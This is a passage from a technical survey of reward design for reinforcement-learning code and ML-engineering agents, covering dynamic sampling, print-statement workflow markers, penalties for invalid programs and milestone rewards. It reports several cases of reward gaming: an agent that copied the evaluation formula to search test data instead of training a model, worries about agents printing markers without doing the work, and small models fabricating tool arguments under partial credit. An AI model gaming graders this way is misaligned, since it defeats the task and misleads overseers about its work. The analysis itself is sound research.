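Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong contribute nothing, so the trainer can leave them out. In DAPO's version, called dynamic sampling, the trainer samples a group of answers for each prompt, discards the all-correct and all-wrong groups, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. This was mainly meant to deal with problems that had become too easy. As training went on, more groups were entirely correct, so fewer prompts contributed to each update and the gradient became noisier. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes DAPO made to GRPO, and it raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

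Skipping prompts that give no signal saves the computation that would be spent on updating the model. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that updates took three to five times as much computation as generating the rollouts, and that only about 20% of prompts gave any signal. The model always got many of the other prompts right.

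Generating the discarded groups still takes compute. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the trainer must run full rollouts for the enlarged sample before it knows which groups to drop. The earlier DAPO paper argues that a few very long responses usually determine the generation time anyway, and it reports reaching the same performance in fewer steps. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling increased the compute required and held back accuracy after about step 75. It attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the inferior ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the cause of the poor result is unclear.

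When a code agent starts cold, most rollouts go into the search for useful groups. If one submission in 64 were valid, the trainer would discard 88% of groups of eight. Filling a batch with 16 useful groups would take about 1,080 rollouts on average, and the update would use only 128 of them. If the success rate is zero, the batch never fills. In a mixture of tasks, the batch fills with those the model can already sometimes solve, and the hardest tasks drop out of training.

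*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of DAPO and proposes giving harder prompts more rollouts, so that a low success rate still produces a signal. This helps with a task that the model solves once in 200 attempts, though it takes a few hundred program runs. If the model never solves the task, no choice of prompts or group sizes can create a gradient. To learn such a task from a binary reward, the model first needs help reaching a success, such as guidance from a stronger model.

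## Rewards for reaching steps of the workflow

One way to restart training when every program fails is to reward each program for how far it got. Yang and colleagues do this with a method they call environment instrumentation. Before a program runs, a second language model adds print statements to it, and the output shows which steps of the workflow the program completed.

### How environment instrumentation works

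Each rollout goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes its plan and program as usual.
2. A separate copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives the program and inserts print statements into it. The weights of this copy stay frozen throughout training.
3. The sandbox runs the altered program.
4. A pattern search looks through the terminal output for seven fixed phrases, the workflow markers.
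5. If the submission is valid, the reward is the task score. If not, the reward depends on the number of markers found.

The training algorithm then updates the agent on the program it originally wrote, without the added lines.

The prompt for the inserting model lists the seven print statements and describes their purpose as debugging. Under its rules, the model may place a print statement only after the program has performed the corresponding operation, and may add the two statements about losses (measures of prediction error) only to programs that compute losses. The model must return the whole script in one code block and change nothing else.

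The paper prints the 29-line pizza program before and after this treatment. The inserting model used five of the seven markers.

| Marker | Position in the pizza program |
|---|---|
| imported packages | After the last import |
| loaded data | After the program has read both data files |
| defined model | After it has created the random forest |
| training loss: | Absent, because the program never computes this loss |
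| trained model | After training |
| testing loss: | Absent, for the same reason |
| predicted test labels | After the predictions |

Building the features and writing the submission file have no markers. Because there are two loss markers, programs that fail at the same point can earn different rewards if only one of them measures its own error. The agent also sees the printed measurements when Yang and colleagues ask it to improve an earlier solution, because the prompt includes that solution's terminal output.

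In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues say they use a separate model to insert the print statements because an agent that wrote its own could learn to print the phrases without doing the work. They also prefer print statements to a language model that judges programs directly, because they consider such judges unreliable. The separate model only places the statements, and whether they print depends on how the program runs.

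The method still relies on a three-billion-parameter model to copy a whole program without mistakes. If the copy drops a line or misplaces a bracket, a working program crashes and the agent receives the reward for a failure. The paper gives no error rate for this step. Instrumentation also requires an extra model response for every rollout, at least as long as the program itself.

### The reward formula

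Let $s$ be the task score and $m$ the number of markers in the output. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the submission is valid} \\ -10 + 0.1\,m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A failed program therefore receives a reward between −10 and −9.3. On the pizza task, a valid submission receives between 0 and 1, which is always higher. Yang and colleagues made the gap this wide to discourage the model from collecting markers instead of producing submissions.

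Suppose the agent writes a variant of the pizza program whose only mistake is to give the classifier the raw text of the test requests, instead of their word features, at the prediction step. The program imports its packages and prints the first marker. It then prints "loaded data" after reading both files, "defined model" after creating the random forest and "trained model" after training it. The next line raises an error because the classifier accepts only numbers, so the program stops before printing "predicted test labels" or writing a submission file. The search finds four markers, so the reward is −10 + 0.4 = −9.6.

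A program that looks for train.csv instead of train.json stops after the first marker and earns −9.9. Without markers, both programs would earn −10.

The number of markers measures how far a program ran, which can differ from how close it was to correct. A program with a missing bracket on its last line never starts, so it gets −10 although one character would fix it. A program that completes all the marked steps but saves its predictions under the wrong column name gets the same reward as one that crashes while saving.

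Markers have no effect on the reward of a valid submission, so they do not directly discourage agents from avoiding machine learning altogether, the other problem Yang and colleagues hoped to address. On tweet-sentiment-extraction, a task of finding the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment, an agent trained on the score alone settled on a program that trained no model. The program contained a copy of the evaluation formula and used it to search the test tweets for the best phrase. Under the reward formula above, such a program would still earn its task score. Instrumentation can help only indirectly, by rewarding failed programs that do train a model until some of them become valid and score better.

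### Markers in GRPO

In a group of eight rollouts with no valid submission, the programs might print 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 markers, which gives an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.22. The last column of the table shows what happens if the best program instead makes a valid submission that scores 0.6.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage if all eight fail | Advantage with one valid submission |
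|---|---|---|---|
| Two with no markers | −10.0 | −1.22 | −0.41 |
| Two with one marker | −9.9 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Three with two markers | −9.8 | +0.41 | −0.35 |
| One with four markers | −9.6 | +2.04 | – |
| One valid submission in its place | 0.6 | – | +2.65 |

In the all-fail group, the update makes the program that reached the prediction step more likely and the programs that printed nothing less likely.

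In this group, a reward of 0.01 or 5 per marker would give practically the same advantages as 0.1. Subtracting the mean removes the −10, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.1. GRPO therefore amplifies even very small differences. If seven programs print nothing and the eighth imports its packages but gets no further, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a valid submission would have among seven identical failures.

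Once one submission in a group is valid, the standard deviation rises from about 0.12 to 3.47, which shrinks the gap between failures with no markers and failures with two from 1.63 to 0.06. Programs with two markers, which the first update would have made more likely, now become less likely. The markers thus lose most of their influence as soon as a group contains a valid submission, without any schedule for phasing them out. In groups that still have no valid submission, they supply the whole signal.

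Markers provide a learning signal only if the model's failures vary enough that the eight programs reach different numbers of markers. When all eight fail to parse, or all eight stop after loading the data, every advantage is zero again.

All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the update that makes the four-marker program more likely also reinforces the faulty line that crashed it. Over many rollouts this should do little harm if the correct opening steps recur while the mistakes vary. A mistake that the model makes in most of its programs is a bigger problem, because the highest-scoring failed programs will usually contain it too.

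### Markers in PPO

Yang and colleagues used PPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so the sizes of the −10 and the 0.1 both affect the advantages. If the critic has learned to predict −9.85, the average reward of the eight failed programs, the program with four markers has an advantage of 0.25 and those with none have −0.15. A valid submission scoring 0.6 would have an advantage of 10.45, about 42 times that of the best failure. In GRPO, the corresponding advantages were 2.65 for the valid submission and 2.04 for the best failure.

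The critic must also learn this prediction first, and the markers have little effect until its error has shrunk to a few tenths. Some PPO software standardises the advantages across each batch, which would restore much of GRPO's amplification whenever a batch contains no valid submission.

Yang and colleagues weight each program's advantage by its running time, scaled by the batch average, and this also affects the markers. A program that crashes during its imports stops almost at once and hardly counts, while one that trains a large model before crashing counts heavily. The weight applies to both positive and negative advantages, so the update depends mostly on programs that got as far as training.

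### The ablation

To measure the effect of instrumentation, Yang and colleagues trained models with and without it. They plot the results for tweet-sentiment-extraction, plant-pathology and an essay-scoring task. The curves show the mean task score of 128 programs, counting each invalid program as −10. They exclude the rewards for markers, so those rewards cannot raise the curves directly. With instrumentation, the average score rose faster and levelled off sooner.

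Invalid programs count as −10 and valid ones usually score between −1 and 1, so the curves mostly track the share of valid submissions. For example, if valid programs score 0.6 on average, a mean of −4.7 corresponds to half of the programs being valid. The plots are good evidence that markers help agents learn to write valid programs faster on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the predictions.

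One plant-pathology run never produced a valid solution, which made the results on that task vary widely. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse reward and write that they saw such failures more often without instrumentation. This implies that some also occurred with it, so instrumentation seems to make a permanent cold start less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The conference version adds that the best solutions from PPO with instrumentation were 22.06% better than those from plain PPO. The other two changes to the training method had smaller effects. Weighting by running time improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average, and asking the model to improve earlier solutions improved results by 8%.

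The 22.06% figure is hard to interpret. The paper does not state which tasks it covers, and the tasks have different metrics. On some of them, a modest gain can be a large percentage increase because the starting score is low. Inside AIDE, for instance, the untrained model scored 0.027 on tweet-sentiment-extraction. It is also unclear how the comparison treats runs that have no best score because they produced no valid solution.

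### Results against prompted models

In the paper's headline result, Qwen2.5-3B trained with all three changes beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold on 8 of 12 tasks, and by an average of 22% across all 12. The paper first appeared in September 2025, but the Claude scores come from the original MLE-bench runs of 2024, and that model is now several generations old.

Results on individual tasks varied widely around this average. On leaf-classification, the trained model's error was 72% lower than Claude's, but on a patent phrase-matching task its score was 35% lower. On the pizza task, it scored 0.663 and Claude scored 0.627. Claude made no valid submission on detecting-insults, and the trained model beat it on 8 of the other 11 tasks. The paper describes its model as the best on 8 tasks, but in its table the model beats all the prompted models on only 7. On two others, a Llama or GPT-4o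 agent scored slightly higher.

Each score for the trained model is the best of 128 programs, and the scores depend on that number. On the pizza task, the best of 8 scored 0.621, slightly below Claude, and the best of 64 scored 0.663. Yang and colleagues took the best program because AIDE also keeps the best one from its search, but AIDE selects it without access to the grader's scores. The trained model received those scores as rewards, and they were also used to pick the best of its final programs. Some of the trained model's lead may therefore come from fitting the test data.

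### The Stanford run

The Stanford course report uses the same reward formula with a different list of markers: importing packages, loading data, defining a model, training it, predicting and creating a submission. It leaves out the two loss markers in Yang and colleagues' list and adds one for writing the submission file. A program that writes a file with a wrong column name can therefore earn more than one that crashes while saving. This difference matters most late in the cold start, when many programs run almost to the end.

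Before any training, about 1% of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's programs were valid. The student gave the model a supervised warm start, then trained it with GRPO for 100 updates of 128 rollouts each. Of these 12,800 rollouts, 11,595 (90.6%) were valid. At step 100, all 128 training rollouts and all 16 validation rollouts were valid. The validation rollouts scored 0.629, mostly with one simple kind of program.

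The model clearly learned to make valid submissions, but it is unknown how much the markers contributed. The 1,205 failures in the whole run would fill fewer than ten batches, so valid submissions must have become common early. The warm start may have taught the model much of this before GRPO began, but the report does not give the validity rate between the two stages. Even a 20% rate after fine-tuning would have put at least one valid submission in 83% of groups of eight, and GRPO could have learned from the task score alone.

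The report calls the markers essential because most early failures would otherwise receive the same reward. That argument is sound for groups in which every attempt fails, but the report includes no run without markers to test it.

In the run with Phi-4-mini, the rate of valid submissions started close to the untrained model's and rose to 91.4% over about 45 steps, so reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the increase. But the run does not show that markers were necessary. At a rate of 4%, a batch of 128 almost always contains a few valid submissions, and these might have been enough for the model to learn from without markers.

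### Milestone rewards for other agents

Work from 2026 applies the same idea to larger models and longer tasks. *T1* (2026) trains an agent that works through a command-line terminal. Complete successes were too rare to learn from on many of its training tasks, so it replaces the binary reward with credit for each requirement met. The most direct test of progress rewards is *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026), which also trains terminal agents.

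One of their tasks is to build a clean database from six months of messy retail records. A program generates each task by first creating the correct data and then corrupting it, so the correct state after every stage is known. After each of the agent's turns, a scorer compares its files with these states and computes a progress value $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. The reward for a whole rollout is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi$$

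where the first term is 1 if the agent submits a fully correct result and 0 otherwise. A successful rollout earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so success always ranks first.

This measure is stricter than a workflow marker because $\Phi$ rises only if the agent's output is correct, whereas a program can print "Loaded data" after reading the wrong file. Each stage's credit is also capped by the lowest score among the stages it depends on, so an agent that computes totals from a wrong table gets no credit for the totals. However, someone must build tasks with known correct intermediate states, because ordinary Kaggle competitions do not provide them.

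Such a reward is needed because the model rarely succeeds at first. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved 3.2% of the training tasks in one attempt each. In one group of eight rollouts that Hu and colleagues examined after training, none earned anything under a pass/fail reward, but their rewards differed under the progress reward. Two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of space for text, and one built a complete database but never submitted it.

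To isolate the effect, Hu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards and tested it on 18 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. The full method also compares each turn with the same turn in other rollouts. A simpler version standardises advantages over whole rollouts, as the pass/fail run does.

| Training | Mean score | Mean best score in five attempts | Tasks solved in five attempts |
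|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass/fail reward | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 |
| Progress reward, simpler version | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |
| Progress reward, full method | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 |

Training with the pass/fail reward produced no measurable improvement, while both progress rewards raised the model's partial scores. The effect on complete solutions is much less certain because the model solved only one additional task. Training with the progress reward also took less compute, at 9.0 GPU-hours per step for the full method against 16.7 for pass/fail, probably because fewer groups had to be thrown away.

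Which rollouts receive progress credit also matters. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) tests this on agents that operate phone apps through the screen. Removing the basic progress reward from failed rollouts hurt performance more than any other change to the reward. Adding the same reward to successful rollouts also hurt performance. The tasks are very different from machine learning engineering, but both results favour the form of Yang and colleagues' formula, in which markers count only for failures.

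Successful rollouts also need to receive clearly more reward than failed ones. *Terminal-RSI* (2026) examined 4,352 rollouts under a reward that counted passed checks and had no bonus for finishing the task. Failed rollouts received 50.09% of the total reward, and 48 of them had passed every check that ran. The developers then introduced a reward that scores strict success above partial success.

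*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives software-repair agents credit for individual actions instead of at the end. One milestone is finding the relevant files. A relevant file counts 0.2 when its path appears in search results and 1 when the agent has read its contents. The reward for an action is the increase in the agent's overall progress, so reading the same file again earns nothing. Rewarding individual actions avoids part of the credit problem in GRPO. This credit is added to an advantage based on success or failure, and it is all that remains when every attempt in a group fails. It is not rescaled afterwards, so the milestone weights matter. Finding all the relevant files adds only 0.05 to the progress measure, whereas repairing all the failing tests adds 0.2.

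The closest comparison in machine learning engineering is the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose agents write and run code over up to 20 turns. Their reward, which has a maximum of 1, gives up to 0.1 for using the required reasoning tags, 0.3 for a valid output file, 0.1 for beating a median threshold, 0.2 for reaching bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. It gives no credit for loading data or training a model, so its milestones start roughly where Yang and colleagues' markers end.

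They compared this with a sparse reward that kept the 0.1 for tags and gave the other 0.9 only for gold. The table shows their percentages as numbers of tasks out of the 22 in MLE-bench Lite.

| Model | Valid: untrained | Valid: sparse | Valid: milestones | Medals: untrained | Medals: sparse | Medals: milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
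| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15 | 19 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The milestones increased the number of medals for all three models, but the sparse reward did not increase it for any. Only the 30B result supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that rewarding a valid file stabilises basic reliability. The 14B model made the same number of valid submissions with either reward, and the 8B model made fewer with milestones than before training.

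The experiment also cannot separate the effect of rewarding a valid file from the effect of rewarding the lower performance tiers, because the sparse version removes both rewards together. None of these models had a cold-start problem, since each made valid submissions on about 70% of the tasks before training. A test of the markers themselves would have to start from a model that almost never submits a valid file and change only the reward for failed programs. Yang and colleagues' ablation is still the closest to such a test.

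## Penalties for invalid attempts

In Yang and colleagues' formula, a failed program starts from −10 and gains at most 0.7 from markers. The large penalty keeps every failure below ordinary valid submissions, so an agent can't earn more by collecting markers than by submitting a file. But it also strongly discourages the agent from trying any method that might fail. On at least one task, −10 seems to have been too small a penalty to keep valid submissions above failed ones.

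### Why failures rank below valid submissions

If failed programs started from 0 instead of −10, a program for the pizza task could print all seven markers, crash before saving its predictions, and earn 0.7. That is more than the 0.663 that Yang and colleagues report for their trained model's best valid programs. The short random forest program prints only five markers, but it would still earn 0.5 if it crashed at the end, as much as a valid file that gives every row the same probability.

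Yang and colleagues write that valid scores are generally between −1 and 1, so the penalty puts them at least 8.3 above the best failure. They wanted this gap as a second safeguard because they thought the agent could still game the markers even with a frozen model inserting the print statements.

A much smaller penalty would give the same ranking. If no valid submission scores below −1, any starting value below −1.7 ranks every failure below every valid submission. On the pizza task, where scores are never negative, −0.8 would be enough. Yang and colleagues also tried rescaling the reward to a range of 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference. If they rescaled the penalty along with the scores, the proportions stayed the same, so the result is weak evidence about how large the penalty should be.

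### How the size of the penalty affects training

When every program in a GRPO group fails, the −10 penalty cancels out and only the markers distinguish the programs. When a group has both valid and invalid programs, the penalty has an effect, but increasing it does not push the model away from failures any harder. In the table's group of eight, one program fails, six score 0.63 and one scores 0.66.

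| Reward for the failure | Advantage of the failure | Advantage at 0.63 | Advantage at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.64 | +0.357 | +0.500 |
| −1 | −2.65 | +0.370 | +0.425 |
| −9.5 | −2.65 | +0.377 | +0.386 |

A larger penalty hardly changes the failure's advantage, because it also raises the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. It mainly shrinks the differences between the valid programs' advantages. When the failure's reward is −9.5, the better solution has an advantage of 0.386 and the other six valid programs have 0.377, so the update favours all seven almost equally.

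If the eighth program had also scored 0.63, the better solution would have an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. GRPO can therefore learn to prefer the better method mainly from groups without failures. The share of groups of eight with no failures falls from 92% when 99% of programs are valid to 43% when 90% are valid.

Under PPO, a larger penalty also prolongs the noisy early phase before the critic has learned the reward for failure. Yang and colleagues set a clipping range of 0.5 for the critic's predictions. In the usual form of PPO, this removes the incentive to move a prediction by more than 0.5 per batch, so the critic would need about 20 batches to get from 0 to a penalty of −10, but about four to get to −2. Their cap on gradient size limits the damage in the meantime.

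### The cost in caution

Let $p$ be the probability that a method produces a valid submission, $s$ its average score when valid and $m$ the average number of markers when it fails. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,s + (1-p)(-10 + 0.1\,m)$$

Suppose failed programs print five markers on average, so that a failure is worth −9.5. An agent whose usual method is valid 99% of the time and scores 0.63 has an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.63 − 0.01 × 9.5, or about 0.529. A method that scores 0.66 does better only if

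$$0.66\,p - 9.5\,(1-p) > 0.529$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 98.7%. An increase in the failure rate from 1% to 1.3% is enough to cancel the gain. If failures were worth 0, the new method could fail 5.5% of the time before it lost its advantage.

By the same calculation, the penalty can favour programs that do no machine learning. A file with the same probability in every row is easy to write and scores 0.5. If such a file is always valid, a trained classifier that scores 0.63 must be valid 98.7% of the time to match its reward on average. If failures scored 0, the classifier would need to be valid only 79% of the time.

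Whether this caution is a fault depends on how people use the agent. If they run only one program, a method that often fails is a poor choice. But Yang and colleagues evaluate their agent by the best of 128 programs. A method that is valid half the time, and always scores 0.66 when valid, would almost certainly score 0.66 at least once in 128 attempts. Training would still push the agent away from this method, because its expected reward is −4.42.

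The evidence that agents become this cautious is indirect. In the Stanford run, the model ended up writing mostly one simple kind of program, which scored 0.629. In a run without running-time weights, Yang and colleagues' agent settled on logistic regression, which scored 0.64 in under a second, although slower random forests scored 0.65. They attribute this to fast programs being overrepresented in the batches. But slow programs also risk a timeout, and under this reward the timeout penalty is about a thousand times as large as the 0.01 improvement. Neither experiment varied the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

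### Valid scores below the penalty

A fixed penalty ranks failed attempts below all valid ones only if valid scores can't fall below it. For metrics where lower is better, Yang and colleagues use the negated score as the reward. One such task is lmsys-chatbot-arena, where the agent builds a model to predict which of two chatbot responses a user preferred. The grader uses log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the submission gave to the actual outcome. Confident wrong predictions can make the log loss very large, and therefore the reward very negative.

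Yang and colleagues report a log loss of 11.48 on this task for the untrained Qwen2.5-3B in AIDE, which is what a submission would score if it gave the actual outcome a probability of about one in 97,000 every time. With the sign flipped, the reward would be −11.48, lower than the −10 for a program that fails completely. This reward is inferred from their table and reward rule, because they do not report individual rewards from training. The high loss is unlikely to be a fluke, because GPT-4o averaged 10.32 on the same task with the MLAB scaffold.

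In a GRPO group with seven complete failures and one valid submission at −11.48, the valid submission would have an advantage of −2.65 and each failure +0.38, so the update would make the only valid program less likely. PPO would also favour the failures once the critic had learned to predict a return of about −10.

Training still lowered the log loss to 1.081, so the reversed ranking did not prevent learning. Some early programs probably made less extreme predictions and earned far more than −10. Giving equal probabilities to the three possible outcomes (either response wins, or they tie) results in a log loss of about 1.10, so the trained model's best result was only slightly better than an uninformed guess.

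Lowering the penalty to −100 would probably restore the ranking on this task, but it would also make caution about ten times as valuable on every other task. Setting a minimum for valid scores is better.

### Tian and Yang's reward

Tian and Yang do this in their 2026 work on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite. On 15 tasks, the metric is bounded and higher is better, so they use it directly. On the other seven, lower is better, and the reward is the share of entries on the competition's leaderboard that the submission beats, with ties counting as half:

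$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[\ell_i \text{ is worse than } g] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\ell_i = g]\right)$$

Here $g$ is the submission's result, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ are the leaderboard entries, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A terrible log loss now earns 0, well above the −10 for an invalid submission. But every submission worse than the entire leaderboard earns 0, so a weak model gets no credit for improving until it beats at least one entry. Tian and Yang did not train on lmsys-chatbot-arena, which is not one of the 22 tasks.

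Their method also rewards speed, which creates another way for failures to receive more reward than working programs. It subtracts $\hat\rho\,\delta$ from the reward, where $\delta$ is the program's running time and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of how much reward per second the agent's better programs earn. If a failure received 0 minus this penalty, a program that crashed on its first line would end up with almost 0. With $\hat\rho$ at 0.01 per second, a program that scores 0.66 in 115 seconds would receive 0.66 − 1.15 = −0.49, less than the instant crash.

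Tian and Yang therefore charge every invalid program for the full time limit $\delta_{\max}$, in addition to the −10:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} s - \hat\rho\,\delta & \text{if the submission is valid} \\ -10 - \hat\rho\,\delta_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The time limit is 600 seconds on most tasks and 1,200 seconds on four, including the pizza task. At the same $\hat\rho$, every failure on the pizza task would receive −22. If failures were penalized only for their own running time, the additional −10 would not always rank them below valid programs. An instant crash would receive about −10, while a valid program that scored 0.66 after 1,190 seconds would receive −11.24. Penalizing failures for the full time limit ensures that a valid program always ranks higher, because its score is at least 0 and its running time is at most $\delta_{\max}$.

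The baseline in Tian and Yang's experiments has no time penalty and gives invalid programs a flat −10. Neither reward includes markers, and they do not explain why. They may have needed markers less because their model, Qwen3.5-4B, is newer and larger than the one Yang and colleagues trained, and was allowed 2,500 tokens per response instead of 1,024. Their agent can also learn about a failure from the prompt, which includes the error message when the task is to improve an earlier program that failed. But if a whole batch fails, every program still gets the same reward.

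The reward also includes a bonus of 0.5 for a valid program that scores higher than every solution stored so far, which offsets some of the caution the penalty causes. In the earlier example, with failures at −10 and no charge for time, the method that scores 0.66 would need to be valid only 94.3% of the time while it earned the bonus. Later programs with the same score do not get the bonus, so the effect is brief.

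For a second task, training a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible, Tian and Yang derived the baseline's penalty from the worst valid result. Runs that reach the target earn minus their running time in seconds, plus a bonus for getting the loss below the target. The time limit is 1,500 seconds, so these runs earn at least −1,500. Valid runs that miss the target earn between −1,500 and −2,100, depending on how far they miss it, and invalid runs earn −3,000. This approach works for any task where the experimenter can bound the worst valid reward. Tian and Yang did not test different penalties, so their experiments show that training can work with this design but not how much the design helps.

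### Training on failures alone

A penalty shows a model what to avoid, but it is not obvious how much the model can learn from that. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight attempts each. They trained some models only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1, and others only on right answers, with a reward of +1. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

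Rewarding right answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results for a single attempt, but the trained model did worse than the starting model when both had more than eight attempts, because its answers had become too concentrated on solutions it had already found. Penalizing wrong answers improved single attempts almost as much and kept the answers diverse, so the model roughly matched or beat the starting model even with 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B, trained with its long reasoning mode switched off, solved 94.0% of the test problems in one attempt with penalties for wrong answers and 93.9% with GRPO.

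Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that when training makes a token less likely, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to what they already have. Suppose a model writes "train.csv" 90% of the time on the pizza task and the correct "train.json" 9% of the time. Penalizing "train.csv" mostly raises the probability of "train.json". If the model's second choice is instead "data.csv" and it almost never writes "train.json", the same penalty mostly raises the probability of another wrong name. Penalties therefore work best when the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability, which is often not true during a cold start.

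The policy gradient gives another reason to expect trouble. Since the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over all responses is zero, giving failures −1 and ignoring successes has the same average effect as giving successes +1 and ignoring failures:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

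If the model never succeeds, rewarding successes and penalizing failures both give an average update of zero. If it succeeds once in 64 attempts, a batch of 128 has about two successes and 126 failures. The two methods still give the same average update, but if individual gradients are of similar size, the sum over the failures is about eight times as noisy. When 90% of attempts succeed, the failures give the less noisy signal. This equivalence is exact only for the basic policy gradient. Limits on update size and repeated steps on the same batch complicate it, but it fits the experiments well.

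*Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks where the models started out strong and tasks where they started out weak. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and SynLogic contains logic puzzles. The last column shows DAPO, which learns from both successes and failures.

| Model and task | Start | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
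| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On SynLogic, which both models almost always failed at first, training on failures alone did not improve either model. It also slightly lowered Llama's score on a broader reasoning test, from 38.6 to 34.2. Qwen's answers stayed more varied on the logic tasks, but its accuracy was lower, so diversity did not help without some successes. Adding failures to successes in training, however, raised Qwen's SynLogic score from 24.8 to 42.6.

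*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also concludes that a model needs to train on both successes and failures. Training only on successes quickly made responses less varied and shorter. Sana and colleagues similarly saw responses collapse to 16 tokens when they ignored failures. Training only on failures kept the variety, but even on a mathematics-trained Qwen model it merely matched DAPO when the model had 32 attempts per problem.

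According to *NGRPO* (2025), performance can also collapse if every wrong answer gets the same fixed negative advantage, not scaled to the group. The paper proposes adding an imaginary perfect rollout to each all-fail group before computing the advantages. With eight failures scored 0 and the imaginary rollout scored 1, each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 if the imaginary rollout counts in both the mean and the standard deviation.

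The group now updates the model, but all eight programs have the same advantage, so the update does not favour the one that came closest. On a task that the model never solves, these updates cancel out on average, as do those from an untrained critic in PPO. This approach is more useful when the model sometimes succeeds and a group with no successes is partly due to bad luck.

### Penalties on single actions

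Agents that take many actions can avoid penalties by doing less. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) loses reward for malformed tool calls, repeated searches and the number of calls it makes. It could avoid all three penalties by answering from memory without searching, so the reward also includes positive terms for a correct answer and for an answer that draws on the retrieved passages. A machine learning agent that writes one program can't avoid its penalty this way, because writing nothing is invalid. The closest equivalent is submitting the constant file, which avoids the risks of training a model.

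Researchers disagree about how strict penalties for small mistakes should be. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains models to call tools, found that small errors in format or arguments could push the reward close to zero early in training, leaving sparse or unstable gradients. It therefore gives partial credit for calls that resemble the correct one. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that partial credit worked poorly for small models. When minor errors only reduced the reward, the models kept adding unnecessary text, made up arguments when uncertain and made extra calls as a hedge. Giving no reward when there was any error worked better.

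These results are compatible if the models differed in how often they could already produce a perfect call. A strict reward can work once some attempts in most groups are fully correct, but before then it recreates the cold-start problem. This would favour lenient rewards early in training and strict ones later, although neither paper tests this switch on a code agent.

Another option is to score validity separately from success. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) gives each rollout one advantage for completing the task and another for avoiding execution errors, such as crashing code or rejected actions. Each advantage is normalized with its own mean and standard deviation, so if every rollout in a group fails the task, those with fewer errors still get a higher advantage. Similarly, the trainer could compare scores only among valid programs, so that a failure at −9.5 would no longer hide the difference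 between the scores 0.63 and 0.66 in the earlier example.

For an agent that writes a single program, however, separate scoring would not solve the cold start. When all eight programs in a group crash, they are equally invalid, so both advantages are zero.

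## Rewards for compiling, running and passing some of the tests

Most work on training code models uses unit tests, which run a program on a known input and compare its output with the right answer. A grader with 20 tests gets 20 results for each program, so it can tell apart programs that run to the end but give wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether the reward should use this information. Partial credit for passing some of the tests has helped a model start learning problems it had never solved. But when partial credit was the only reward, it led to slightly worse models than pass/fail rewards in two comparisons where the starting model was already fairly strong.

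### CodeRL's scale

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each. It used an early reward for partial progress, with four values that graded failures by type.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when run on the tests | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
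| It passes every test | +1.0 |

In Python, the first level covers programs that do not parse, for instance because of one extra space at the start of a line.

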